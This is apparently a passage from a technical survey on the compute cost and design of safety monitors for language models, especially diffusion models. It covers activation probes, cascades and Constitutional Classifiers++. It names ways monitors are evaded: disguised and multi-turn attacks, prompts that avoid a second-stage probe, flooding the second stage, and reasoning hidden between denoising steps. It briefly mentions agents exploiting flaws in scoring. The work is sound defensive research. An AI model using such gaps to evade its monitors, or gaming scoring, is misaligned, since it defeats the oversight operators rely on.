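A text monitor may also be the wrong tool for checking actions. *HaloGuard 2.0* excludes tool calls and actions from its scope, except where they appear as text in the reply. Whether it is safe to delete a folder depends on what the folder contains, which a classifier trained on harmful writing cannot check.

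### Reading a block before it is finished

A monitor can also use a diffusion model's internal activations before the text is final. Each denoising step generates a new set of activations for the whole block, and a probe can read them as they appear. DiffusionGemma takes about twelve steps per block, so a probe could assess the block about twelve times before the reader sees any of it.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *D²-Monitor*, combined such opinions into a verdict. At every step, their software averages the activations of one layer over all positions in the text. A linear probe, which is simply a weighted sum of those numbers, gives a score $d_s$ for step s. Its sign is the probe's verdict, safe or unsafe, and its distance from zero indicates how clear-cut the case is. The researchers call a step hesitant if the score lies within a margin τ of zero, and count the hesitant steps:

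$$n_\tau = \sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|d_s| < \tau\,\big]$$

Here S is the number of denoising steps, and the term in the sum is 1 for a hesitant step and 0 otherwise.

The number of hesitant steps predicted the probe's errors well. The probe's F1 was around 90% on cases with no hesitant steps and between 55% and 77% on cases with the most. Uncertainty in the generator's choice of tokens predicted the errors less well.

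D²-Monitor uses the count to decide how much computation to spend on each case. If $n_\tau$ is at most a chosen limit λ, the monitor takes a majority vote over the linear probe's verdicts at all steps. Otherwise it passes the case to a larger probe, which reads only the stretch from the first hesitant step to the last. Liu and colleagues trained the larger probe only on cases with at least one hesitant step. They tried two designs: a small neural network that averages the stretch, and one that learns which steps to weigh most. With the first design, on one model, about a quarter of the test prompts went to the larger probe.

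They tested the method on four diffusion models from the LLaDA family, three with 8 billion weights and one with 16 billion, using three datasets:

- **WildGuardMix** has about 87,000 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them written to get past safety systems.
- **ToxicChat** has about 10,000 prompts from real conversations, split evenly between training and testing.
- **OpenAI-Moderation** has 1,680 prompts and served only as a test of monitors trained on WildGuardMix.

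D²-Monitor beat all eight competing probe designs in every combination. When training and test prompts came from the same dataset, its F1 was 1.4 to 3.5 points above the best competitor's. For LLaDA-8B-Instruct on WildGuardMix, the version with the simpler second probe caught 84.9% of harmful prompts and flagged 6.4% of harmless ones. On the largest model, its recall fell to 74%.

The monitor uses an average of at most 0.93 million weights per case across easy and hard cases, compared with more than a billion for Llama Guard 3 1B, an external classifier from Meta. The larger of the monitor's two second-stage designs has 1.59 million weights by itself. The monitor does most of its work while the generator is running, so the simpler version needed less than 1 ms after the text was finished.

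After training on the same data, Llama Guard was about as accurate as D²-Monitor on familiar prompts and better on unfamiliar ones. When both were trained on WildGuardMix, Llama Guard scored 80.4 on ToxicChat, while D²-Monitor scored at most 75.3. All the probes in the study lost accuracy on unfamiliar prompts. Liu and colleagues point out that an attacker who found prompts with few hesitant steps could avoid the second probe. But on WildGuardMix, 64% to 88% of the cases that reached the second probe were adversarial, compared with 47% overall, so for now hesitation does pick out many attacks.

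A larger gap in the evidence is that the labels in all three datasets, as used here, record whether the user's prompt was harmful. If the generator politely refused a harmful request, the correct answer in the test was still "unsafe". The results show that activations during denoising reveal a lot about the request, but not that the monitor can tell a refusal from a harmful answer or catch a harmful answer to an innocent question. *ForeSight* (2026), which describes a monitor for models that write one token at a time, explicitly distinguishes harmful requests from harmful replies and labels each case by the harmfulness of the finished reply. The 13.9% result in *HaloGuard 2.0* is a reason to take this distinction seriously. Before using D²-Monitor to judge outputs, an operator would need to test it on matched pairs of replies.

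### What the early steps reveal

Several studies suggest that whether a model refuses is largely settled in the first few denoising steps. If so, a monitor could act long before the block is complete. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked the diffusion models LLaDA and Dream as they responded to harmful requests. Words such as "sorry" appeared within the first 8% of denoising steps, mostly in positions near the start of the reply.

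Refusal words were also among the model's leading candidates at some point in 98% of LLaDA's unsafe replies and 96% of Dream's, so a monitor that treated their first appearance as proof of safety would pass nearly every unsafe reply. In LLaDA, however, they stayed there for an average of 21.3 consecutive steps before safe replies and 7.4 before unsafe ones. A monitor that measured this persistence might do much better.

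Wang and colleagues turned this into a defence that needs no retraining. If the refusal signal stays strong for three steps in a row and outweighs signs of compliance, the software fixes the refusal word so that later steps cannot replace it. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, unsafe replies fell from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10% to 5.3% for Dream. Scores on school mathematics barely changed, which suggests that the models kept their general ability, but the test doesn't measure whether they now refuse harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

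A monitor that looks for harmful content may have to wait longer than one that looks for a missing refusal. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) measured how closely LLaDA's activations matched a pattern associated with harm. In the first block, the match was weak in the early steps and strongest in the late ones. Risky tokens usually stayed risky once in place, and 72% were still above the threshold 96 steps later. A model can drop its refusal early and fill in the dangerous details afterwards, which suggests that one reading at a fixed step would miss something.

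*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) inspects and repairs text by the block. It first adds some randomness to the choice of which tokens to keep, mostly in the early steps, so that a harmful continuation isn't kept merely because the model gives it a very high probability. It then compares the model's internal state for the user's full prompt with its state for the same request stripped of any wording meant to disguise it. If the two differ too much, the software erases part of the finished block and has the model fill the gaps with different tokens. It repairs only the first block, because later blocks tend to follow from it.

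Across four models and six kinds of attack, the defence reduced the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 27.8%. Adding a written safety reminder to the prompt reduced it further, to 14.7%. On LLaDA, one attack designed for diffusion models still succeeded 59.6% of the time with the full defence, compared with 90% without the block repair.

The block-level audit in Li and colleagues' DiffuGuard mainly detects disguised requests, and checks output less than its name suggests. It uses the model's internal state from the first denoising step, when most of the block is still blank. An operator would also need a way to separate the request from its disguise. Because repair stops after the first block, DiffuGuard offers little protection against a reply that starts safe and becomes harmful several paragraphs later.

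It is unclear how much of this applies to DiffusionGemma. In LLaDA and Dream, an accepted token normally stays, which gives early steps unusual influence. DiffusionGemma can revoke accepted tokens, but Engels and colleagues saw it sometimes settle on a wrong answer too early and fail to recover, so early steps probably matter there too, though perhaps less.

### How much happens out of sight

Because a diffusion model can revise a block before finishing it, it could also do a lot of reasoning between steps without leaving any trace for a monitor that reads only the finished text. Engels and colleagues measured how much hidden reasoning is possible using opaque serial depth, the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something a person can read. Their upper estimates are 21,235 operations for Gemma 4 and 608,016 for DiffusionGemma, which is 28.6 times as many. The DiffusionGemma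 figure assumes the maximum of 48 denoising steps. With the usual 12 to 16, it would be about a third as large.

It also assumes that nobody can read what passes from one step to the next. Besides the draft text, DiffusionGemma passes on a list of numbers for each position, which blends the tokens it is considering there. When the researchers restricted this blend to tokens with a probability above 3%, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. In replies to 800 user prompts, more than 85% of those tokens, even at the first step, were the final token for that position, a token from a nearby position, or something similar in meaning. If we accept that these states are readable, the hidden depth falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times that of Gemma 4.

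A monitor that reads only the finished text can miss readable steps in the drafts. In one experiment, the researchers asked DiffusionGemma for a number sequence in which the word "Gold" replaced any final digit 3. The model sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate the next numbers, and only then replaced it, so the finished text omitted a step on which the answer depended. A monitor could read the drafts as well, but twelve drafts of a 256-token block come to 3,072 tokens, and Engels and colleagues expect this to make monitoring considerably more expensive.

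For now, reading the finished text seems to be enough, since DiffusionGemma matched Gemma 4 in the monitoring tests despite writing shorter reasoning, which is usually harder to monitor. But the test problems took many blocks to solve, and DiffusionGemma works much like an ordinary model from one block to the next, building each block on finished text. Nobody has tested whether reasoning that fits inside a single block is as easy to follow. Future models may have much larger blocks, or training that makes their intermediate states harder to read, so Engels and colleagues urge developers to repeat the audit for each new model.

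## How much computing a monitor needs compared with the model it watches

A service can check more answers at once by buying more chips for its monitor, but each answer still has to wait for its own check. Planners therefore need the compute ratio as well as the decision ratio. The compute ratio is the computing used by the monitors divided by the computing used by the generator for the same text. Speeding up the generator can move the two ratios in opposite directions, because some generators save time by doing more arithmetic.

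Running one token through a network takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every active weight. This gives a rough formula:

$$\text{compute ratio} \approx \frac{r \, P_m}{s \, P_g}$$

Here P_m and P_g are the numbers of active weights in the monitor and the generator, r is how many times the monitor reads each token, and s is how many positions the generator processes for each token in its final output.

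### The same monitor on two generators

Gemma 4 writes one token at a time, so s is 1. With 3.8 billion active weights, it needs about 7.6 billion operations per token. A monitor with 4 billion weights, the size of SentGuard, needs 8 billion to read that token once, so the compute ratio is about 105%. Monitors of about this size are in use. For example, OpenAI's safety model gpt-oss-safeguard-20b has 3.6 billion active weights, according to Microsoft's catalogue page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*.

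DiffusionGemma has the same number of active weights but runs the whole canvas through the network at every denoising step. With 12 to 16 steps, each finished token takes roughly 91 to 122 billion operations. The monitor still needs 8 billion, so the ratio of its compute to DiffusionGemma's drops to between 7% and 9%.

However, the monitor has less time to check DiffusionGemma, which writes 256 tokens in 0.18 seconds, compared with 1.25 seconds for Gemma 4. If a check takes 36 ms, the decision ratio rises from 0.03 for Gemma 4 to 0.20 for DiffusionGemma.

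If a monitoring budget is a fixed percentage of the watched model's computing, the size of the monitor it allows depends on the model. Ten percent of Gemma 4's computing is enough to run a monitor with about 0.4 billion weights, while ten percent of DiffusionGemma's is enough for one with 4.6 to 6.1 billion. However, the budget doesn't guarantee that the larger monitor will finish in time.

### What the estimate leaves out

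The figure of 7% to 9% assumes that the monitor reads each token once and stores its intermediate results. A monitor that rereads the reply from the beginning with every new block reads 2,560 tokens for a 1,024-token reply, which raises the figure to between 16% and 22%.

A monitor that reasons has to generate tokens as well as read them. If it writes 250 tokens about each 256-token block, its operations roughly double and the compute ratio is 13% to 17%, which many services could support. But at Gemma 4's speed, writing those 250 tokens takes 1.2 seconds, about seven times as long as DiffusionGemma needs for the block. Adding chips would not solve the delay, because the monitor writes its tokens one after another.

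The largest omission is the prompt. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 exchanges from Anthropic's Claude.ai and found an average of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. Both kinds of generator read the prompt once, so diffusion doesn't lower the monitor's compute ratio for that part of the exchange. If the 4-billion-weight monitor reads a whole exchange of that length, its compute ratio is again 105% with Gemma 4 and falls only to 72–79% with DiffusionGemma. A monitor that reads only the answer would need about 3% with Gemma 4 and a little over 2% with DiffusionGemma, but it would lose context that helps it interpret the answer.

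The formula also omits two smaller amounts of computing. Networks do extra work to relate each token to all the earlier ones, and this work grows with the length of the text. DiffusionGemma also has to process each finished block once more to store it as context for the next block. This extra pass lowers the monitor's share slightly.

### Drafting and faster chips

In speculative decoding, the extra arithmetic comes from drafted tokens that the full model rejects. In the earlier example, a draft of five tokens adds three to the answer, but the full model processes six positions (the five drafted tokens and the last token of the previous round). So s is 2, each token takes 15.2 billion operations plus a little for the draft model, and the compute ratio is about half what it was.

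A better draft wastes less computing. If the full model accepts all five draft tokens and adds one of its own, it has processed six positions for six tokens, and the compute ratio returns to about 105%. Generation is also fastest in this case, so the monitor has the least time to run, with no reduction in its share of the computing.

Faster chips don't change the number of operations. If only the generator runs on them, the decision ratio rises in proportion to their speed, but if the monitor runs on them too, neither ratio changes. The table compares these cases for the 4-billion-weight monitor, counting only the generated text. The drafting row uses the three-token round above and a drafting wait of 0.4 passes. The faster chips are five times as fast as the original ones.

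| How the generator became faster | Speed | Operations per token | Compute ratio | Decision ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1× | 7.6 billion | 105% | 1× |
| Drafting | 2.1× | just over 15 billion | about 50% | 2.1× |
| Diffusion, 12 to 16 steps | 7× | 91 to 122 billion | 7% to 9% | 7× |
| Faster chips for the generator only | 5× | 7.6 billion | 105% | 5× |
| Faster chips for both | 5× | 7.6 billion | 105% | 1× |

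A service may also get its speed by switching to a smaller model, which makes both ratios worse. If the generator had 1 billion active weights, the same monitor would use four times as much computing as the model it watches.

### Operations and money

Operators pay for chips by the hour, and a chip does much more arithmetic per hour when a monitor reads a whole block in one pass than when a model writes one token at a time. Such a monitor can therefore perform 105% as many operations as the generator and cost far less than 105% as much to run.

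Suppose someone rents a chip to run Gemma 4 for a single user and pays for the monitor's time on a similar chip. Writing 256 tokens takes 1.25 seconds and checking them takes 36 ms, so monitoring adds 3% to the cost. With DiffusionGemma, the same check adds 20%. The monitor's share of the bill rises sevenfold, even though its share of the operations falls by more than 90%. Each check costs the same as before and the total bill is much lower, but a manager who looks only at percentages may think monitoring has become expensive.

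A busy server has little idle capacity, so there the cost should follow the number of operations more closely.

The best-known overhead figure for a monitor is based on token prices, which depend on competition and profit margins as well as chips. Sharma and colleagues reported that their classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The classifiers were two copies of a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, one trained to judge prompts and the other to judge answers. They multiplied the average number of tokens that each model would read or write by Anthropic's list prices. They assumed that the classifiers' instructions were already stored and that the one judging answers read the complete answer once, although in use it gives a score at every token.

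Prompts in their sample were about 32 times as long as answers, so the 23.7% overhead mainly reflects how much cheaper it is to read a prompt with Haiku than with Sonnet. A faster way of writing answers would barely change the overhead, but a price cut could change it even if the amount of computing stayed the same. If Sonnet's price halved and the classifiers cost the same as before, the overhead would rise to 47%. If the same classifiers guarded a model five times as expensive, it would be under 5%.

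### What companies report

According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches, which would be about 19% of the computing used for everything else. The figure covers the company's reasoning monitor, Safety Reasoner, but appears to leave out the small classifiers that choose what Safety Reasoner reads in areas such as biology and self-harm. It is also a peak from launches, when OpenAI often starts with strict policies and a lot of computing, then adjusts the policies as it learns what the risks are in practice.

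In July 2026, OpenAI described new classifiers that read the activations of GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is writing it. In September, it extended monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all external use of GPT-6 Astra with tools. OpenAI says this monitoring has a "significant compute cost".

Anthropic has cut the computing its monitors need from roughly a quarter of what the guarded model uses to a small fraction of that, mostly by reusing computation. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, compares separate classifiers of four sizes with monitors built on the guarded model's own activations. The researchers trained all of them on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to extract information about biological weapons. The test set contained about 6,500 harmful prompts, including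 attacks people had devised against earlier classifiers. The researchers measured each monitor's recall at false positive rates from 0.1% to 10%.

| Monitor | Operations compared with the guarded model | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifier, large | 25% | Best of the four separate classifiers |
| Separate classifier, medium | 9% | Below the large one |
| Separate classifier, small | 2% | Below the medium one |
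| Separate classifier, very small | 0.6% | Weakest of the four |
| Copy of the guarded model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | Slightly above the large classifier |
| Probe with an added question | 3% | Between small and medium |
| Probe with a running average | 0.1% | Between small and medium |
| Probe with a plain average | 0.1% | Below the very small classifier |

The figures for the retrained layer and the two 0.1% probes are illustrative because Anthropic keeps its models' designs secret, so the ranking is more informative than the exact percentages. A single retrained layer does as well as a separate classifier that needs several times as much computing, because it starts from what the large model has already computed about the prompt. Retraining 2, 4, 8 or 16 layers gave no clear improvement over retraining one.

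The two probes that need the least compute differ only in how they combine token scores. One takes a plain average, which dilutes the effect of a dangerous sentence in a long prompt. The other keeps a running average in which the newest token has half the weight, and uses the highest value it reaches.

All these monitors judged only prompts. Cunningham and colleagues note that a probe would have a further advantage in judging answers, because it can run while the model is writing, whereas a separate classifier is always at least one forward pass behind. In a diffusion model, a probe that reads the activations at every denoising step does about twelve times as much work as one that reads them once, so the every-step probe takes about the same share of the computing as a probe on an ordinary model.

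The study did not test the probes against attackers who know about them and try to fool them. It used prompts from red-teamers who were attacking other classifiers on other models. Anthropic's later system, Constitutional Classifiers++, also starts with a probe, and Anthropic says it adds about 1% to the computing needed.

Google also uses probes in production. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe probes that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. These cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model as the classifier. That figure compares two monitors, so it doesn't directly give the probe's computing as a share of the generator's. But a classifier as capable as the generator could roughly double the cost of a service, which would put the probe at roughly 0.01% of the generator's computing.

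These low figures do not include the computing needed for training. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe on prompts of up to a million tokens, the activations no longer fitted in the chips' memory and training took 22 times as much computing. They got similar accuracy with less computing by changing the probe's design and training it on short prompts. Their selected probe, which looks for the highest-scoring stretch of ten tokens, missed 3% of the attacks hidden in long prompts, while a simple probe that averages over all tokens missed 99%. Both probes need almost no computing to run, so this improvement came entirely from design.

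### What a larger monitor catches

More computing often improves detection. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five sizes of the same model family and found that larger classifiers caught more attacks at a fixed false positive rate. Larger prompt classifiers also lost less accuracy on kinds of attack absent from their training data.

The Google study shows where the extra computing helps by comparing the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, two language models given written instructions for the task.

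| | Probe | Flash | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed: short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% | 16.0% |
| Missed: attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% | 13.4% |
| Missed: attacks built up over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% | 20.9% |
| Missed: attacks disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% | 33.9% |
| Flagged: ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Flagged: harmless short security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% | 6.7% |

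Flash missed about half as many attacks as the probe when the intent emerged gradually or the request was disguised. It did no better on plain requests, so most of the computing it used on them was wasted. Kramár and colleagues used the probe to decide the clear cases and sent only the rest to Flash. This gave a lower overall error than using Flash for everything, with about a fiftieth of the computing. The uncertainty is large, though, so many of the differences in overall error could be due to chance.

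Pro, the larger model, cost more than Flash and missed more attacks of every kind in the table. This may be partly because Pro flagged less readily, as its lower false positive rates suggest. An operator can't adjust the threshold of a model that gives only a yes or no, so the two models may simply have been compared at different thresholds.

### When more reasoning helps

A monitor can also use extra computing to reason for longer. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which introduced the tests that Engels and colleagues adapted for DiffusionGemma, found that a weak monitor watching a stronger agent did better when it had more computing for its own reasoning. It improved faster still when it could also read the agent's chain of thought. This is encouraging for operators of fast generators, who may have to use a monitor much smaller than the model it watches.

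More reasoning can still make a monitor catch fewer harmful cases at the low false positive rates that large services need. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) tested classifiers with and without written reasoning on nine safety datasets in *Reasoning's Razor*. One was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, trained specifically for safety classification. With reasoning and its default threshold, it caught 76.9% of harmful cases and flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. With the threshold set to flag only 1% of harmless cases, it caught 13.8% of harmful cases with reasoning and 40.0% without.

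The cause seems to be overconfidence. The researchers interrupted the reasoning after each token and asked for a verdict. In one example, a model's estimate of the chance that a harmless text was unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. When a monitor is almost certain about its mistakes as well as its correct verdicts, no threshold can separate them. Chegini and colleagues found that combining the scores from both modes kept most of the benefits of each, but the operator then has to run both.

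In the earlier example of a service with 100 harmful answers among 100,000, the monitor would catch about 14 of them with reasoning and 40 without, with about 1,000 false alarms in both cases. These numbers are only illustrative because the test sets aren't ordinary traffic. Still, they are a reason to compare monitors at the false positive rate the service can tolerate. Choosing by average accuracy would have favoured the version with reasoning, which is slower, uses more computing and is less useful here.

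Monitoring procedures that combine several model calls have also had mixed results. *No One Monitor Fits All* compared five strategies, including questioning the agent and having models debate its behaviour, with five models as monitors and two types of task. GPT-5 did well simply by judging the agent directly. GPT-4o's AUC rose by 0.31 with a debate in which the judge saw the arguments but not the agent's actions, a very large gain on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, improved less whichever strategy was used.

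The two studies of agents seem to disagree about weak monitors, but they tested different things. A weak model may benefit from thinking longer about the evidence even if it can't judge a debate well. The studies also differ on whether a monitor should see the agent's reasoning. Seeing it helped in *Monitoring Monitorability*, but *No One Monitor Fits All* found that it could mislead judges on tasks where the agent had exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. An operator with computing to spare should probably test monitors with and without the reasoning on the kinds of cases they worry about before using either at scale.

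Some of the extra computing could also go to the generator. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that longer chains of thought are usually easier to monitor, and that a smaller model reasoning for longer can be easier to monitor than a larger one of equal ability, though this takes more computing. A fast generator makes this option more attractive because, at 1,000 tokens per second, 500 more tokens of reasoning add only half a second.

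## Checking everything cheaply and a few cases thoroughly

Probes need almost no computing but miss many disguised requests. Catching more of them takes a larger monitor, which needs much more computing. A cascade checks everything with a small monitor and passes only suspicious cases to a larger one. D²-Monitor, which sends uncertain cases to a larger probe, is a small cascade. Content moderation companies run much larger cascades, often with people as the last stage.

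### What a cascade costs and what it can catch

Let $c_1$ be the first stage's cost per case, $c_2$ the second stage's, and e the escalation rate. Every case goes through the first stage and a fraction e also goes through the second, so the average cost per case is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Cunningham and colleagues use the same formula but count only harmless cases in e, because harmful ones are too rare to affect the total much. In the earlier example of a service with 100,000 answers a day, an escalation rate of 5.5% sends 5,500 answers to the second stage, and at most 100 of them are harmful. The second stage's workload therefore depends almost entirely on how often the first stage raises a false alarm.

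The formula treats every escalated case as average in length. In practice, a long conversation gives the first stage more chances to raise an alarm, and it takes more computing to read. If escalated cases were three times as long as the average, the second term would triple.

A harmful case that the first stage passes never reaches the second. The recall of the whole cascade is

$$R = R_1 \times R_{2|1}$$

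where $R_1$ is the first stage's recall and $R_{2|1}$ is the share of the harmful cases it escalates that the second stage confirms. If the first stage flags 80 of the 100 harmful answers, even a perfect second stage can't catch more than 80. If it flags 98 and the second stage confirms 95% of those, the cascade catches 93. Operators therefore set the first stage to flag generously. They can afford to, because escalation isn't refusal, and someone with a harmless question notices at most a short delay.

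A cascade usually loses some recall anyway. In *CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model, the first stage scores each request in 8 ms and passes the uncertain middle range of scores to a slower stage that generates its verdict. The cascade caught 94.4% of harmful requests and ran the slow stage on about 34% of inputs. The slow stage alone caught 96.7% on a smaller sample, with the same false positive rate of 14.8%. The operator loses about two points of recall and avoids about two thirds of the slow-stage checks.

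Designs differ in which cases the first stage can decide alone. In Google's cascade, the probe decides the clearly harmless and clearly harmful cases and passes about 8% to the language model. Kramár and colleagues found that beyond an optimal point, passing on more cases increased the error. *HydroJEV* (2026) describes a cascade for spotting attacks and faults in water networks. This cascade is more cautious, accepting a harmless result from the fast screen only if a second method agrees and sending a case to review if the screen fails to run on it.

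### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of a cascade tested on real traffic. It describes how the researchers rebuilt the monitors that stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They went through four systems, each meant to fix a weakness of an earlier one.

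The team started with two classifiers, one for prompts and a smaller one that read replies without the prompt. A reply can look harmless without the request it answers, so the team replaced both with a single exchange classifier. It checks the prompt first, then the reply in batches of tokens as Claude writes it, with the whole conversation as context. This was more robust but used 50% more compute, because a larger model read the replies.

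To reduce compute, the team added a smaller exchange classifier as a first stage. It was about a third of the size of the second stage, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the task. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal red-teaming, in which people try to get past the safeguards, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. In the final system, a linear probe on Claude's own activations replaced this classifier and escalated about 5.5%.

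### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

The probe has to give a score at every token, but each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and one later turns into weapons instructions. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout that paragraph, because one of the two exchanges is labelled "harmful".

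The team made two changes. First, they averaged the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token couldn't trigger an alarm. These raw scores are logits, which are positive when harm is more likely than not and negative otherwise. Second, they weighted each position's contribution to the training error by how harmful the probe currently considered it:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

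Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged score at token t, and τ, which the team set to 1, controls how sharply the weight concentrates on the highest scores. In a harmful exchange of only two tokens, scored −4 and +4, the second would get about 3,000 times the weight of the first. The probe can therefore score the opening as harmless without penalty, as long as it scores the harmful part highly. In a harmless exchange, nearly all the weight falls on the worst false alarm. That suits live monitoring, where one false alarm can stop the entire reply.

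Both changes reduced the number of successful attacks, and combining them worked best. Reading all the model's layers also helped, and attacks succeeded about 1.4% of the time in a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges. At the same false positive rate on ordinary conversations, the probe outperformed the smaller external classifier and nearly matched the larger one. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is a drawback for a monitor meant to detect dangerous chemistry and biology.

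When the probe escalates an exchange, its opinion still counts. The final score is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives +2 (an 88% chance of harm) and the classifier gives −3 (about 5%), the combined score is −0.25, or 44%. A strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately positive probe score, but a very high probe score is hard to offset.

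### What the changes saved

The table compares the four systems. The computing figures are relative to the original pair of classifiers. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative computing | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
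|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.01871 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.00885 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.00878 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.00505 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The compute formula explains much of the saving. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per case, a first stage that uses a third as much and escalates 10% of cases brings the average to 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of that total, so reducing the second stage's compute would barely help. A probe that uses almost no compute and escalates 5.5% of cases brings the average to 0.055 units, about one-eighth as much.

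Part of the saving is unrelated to the cascade, since updating the second-stage classifier alone cut computing by a factor of three, from 150 to about 50 on the table's scale. Using two stages cut it to 27.8, a further factor of 1.8, and the probe cut it to 3.5, a further factor of 7.9. Together, these changes cut computing by a factor of about 43. Based on the formula's 0.43, using two stages should have cut computing by a factor of 2.3, somewhat more than the reported 1.8.

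Anthropic reports an overhead of about 1% for the final system on Claude Opus 4.0. On a model that needs less computing, the same monitors would take a larger share. The 4-billion-weight monitor discussed earlier needed 105% of Gemma 4's computing to read each generated token once. If it read only an escalated 5.5% of cases, its average overhead would fall to about 6%, or to about 0.4% to 0.5% with DiffusionGemma as the generator.

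A probe adds more overhead in practice than its arithmetic alone would suggest. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, measured a probe with about 350,000 weights on Beam, a large model made by their company, Reflection AI. The software released each token only after the probe had scored it. With 64 simultaneous users and the probe sharing a chip with the model, total output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 ms. Giving the probe its own chip reduced the output loss to 0.6%, but the operator then needed five chips instead of four. At 1,000 tokens per second, a model could write 97 tokens in the extra 97 ms.

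### How strong is the evidence that it catches as much?

Red-teamers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work, but no attack that got detailed answers to all eight questions. Four attacks had done that against the original classifiers. Nobody in the paid programme did so against the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, with a lot of effort and automated tools.

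The red-teamers found too few vulnerabilities to rank the systems reliably. If the final system were as vulnerable as the two-stage version, they would have found about 1.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, and one or none about 48% of the time. The team also changed the rewards and half the questions after testing the exchange classifier. Still, the results show that a very large cut in computation brought no obvious loss of protection.

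The refusal figures need similar care because the size of the drop depends on the baseline. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop in refusals of harmless queries, measured from the 0.38% rate of its first published system. Compared with the original pair in the table, the drop is about a third, and the final system refuses somewhat more traffic than the two middle ones. At 0.05%, it would still refuse only 50 of 100,000 answers, all from the 5,500 that reach the second stage.

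### Catching up with text already written

A monitor that follows an answer from the beginning keeps its intermediate results and has only the newest tokens to read. The second stage of a cascade arrives late and has to read everything so far, often including a long prompt. If it has n tokens to read, reads u tokens per second, and the generator keeps writing v tokens per second, it catches up after

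$$t = \frac{n}{u - v}$$

Claude.ai exchanges in Anthropic's earlier sample averaged about 19,000 prompt tokens and 600 answer tokens. Suppose the probe raises an alarm when there are 20,000 tokens to read, and the second stage reads 20,000 tokens per second. The second stage needs about one second to catch up, whether the generator writes 100 or 1,000 tokens per second. In that second, the slower generator adds only 100 tokens, but the faster one finishes the average answer before the second stage has caught up.

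The simplest fix is to hold the text from the moment the probe raises an alarm. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a two-stage system delays only a small fraction of inputs. If 5.5% of cases wait one second, the average delay overall is 55 ms, though the affected users still wait the full second. The operator could instead run the second stage on every prompt in advance, but prompts make up most of the text, so this would eliminate most of the savings.

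An early alarm also helps because the second stage can then start reading at the end of the prompt. When Alfano and colleagues replayed successful attacks on Beam, their probe detected most of them before the answer began.

Faster hardware for the second stage would also shorten the wait. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, estimate that a small safety classifier would return a result in 1 ms or less on the chip they have designed, compared with up to about 39 ms on an Nvidia B300. At 1,000 tokens per second, the generator would produce at most one more token during the check, instead of up to about 39. Nobody has built the chip yet, so the estimates come from circuit simulations.

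### When suspicious traffic surges

The average compute estimate assumes a steady escalation rate, but an operator has to buy enough chips for peak demand. Suppose a service completes 100 answers per second and the second stage needs half a second of chip time per case. At 5.5% escalation, 5.5 cases arrive per second and keep 2.75 chips busy. An operator with four chips can handle eight cases per second, which appears to leave enough spare capacity.

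If escalation rises to 20%, 20 cases arrive per second and the load is 3.6 times as high. This exceeds capacity by 12 cases per second, so a one-minute surge creates a backlog of 720 cases. The table shows the operator's options for handling them.

| Response | Effect of a one-minute surge | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep spare capacity | No lasting backlog | At least ten chips instead of four, mostly idle on ordinary days |
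| Put cases in a queue | The last case waits 90 seconds, and the backlog takes almost five more minutes to clear | Long delays, or exposure if the text goes out first |
| Refuse cases that don't fit | 12% of all answers refused | Many harmless users turned away |
| Release cases that don't fit | 720 suspicious answers go out with only the first check | An attacker can overload the second stage on purpose |

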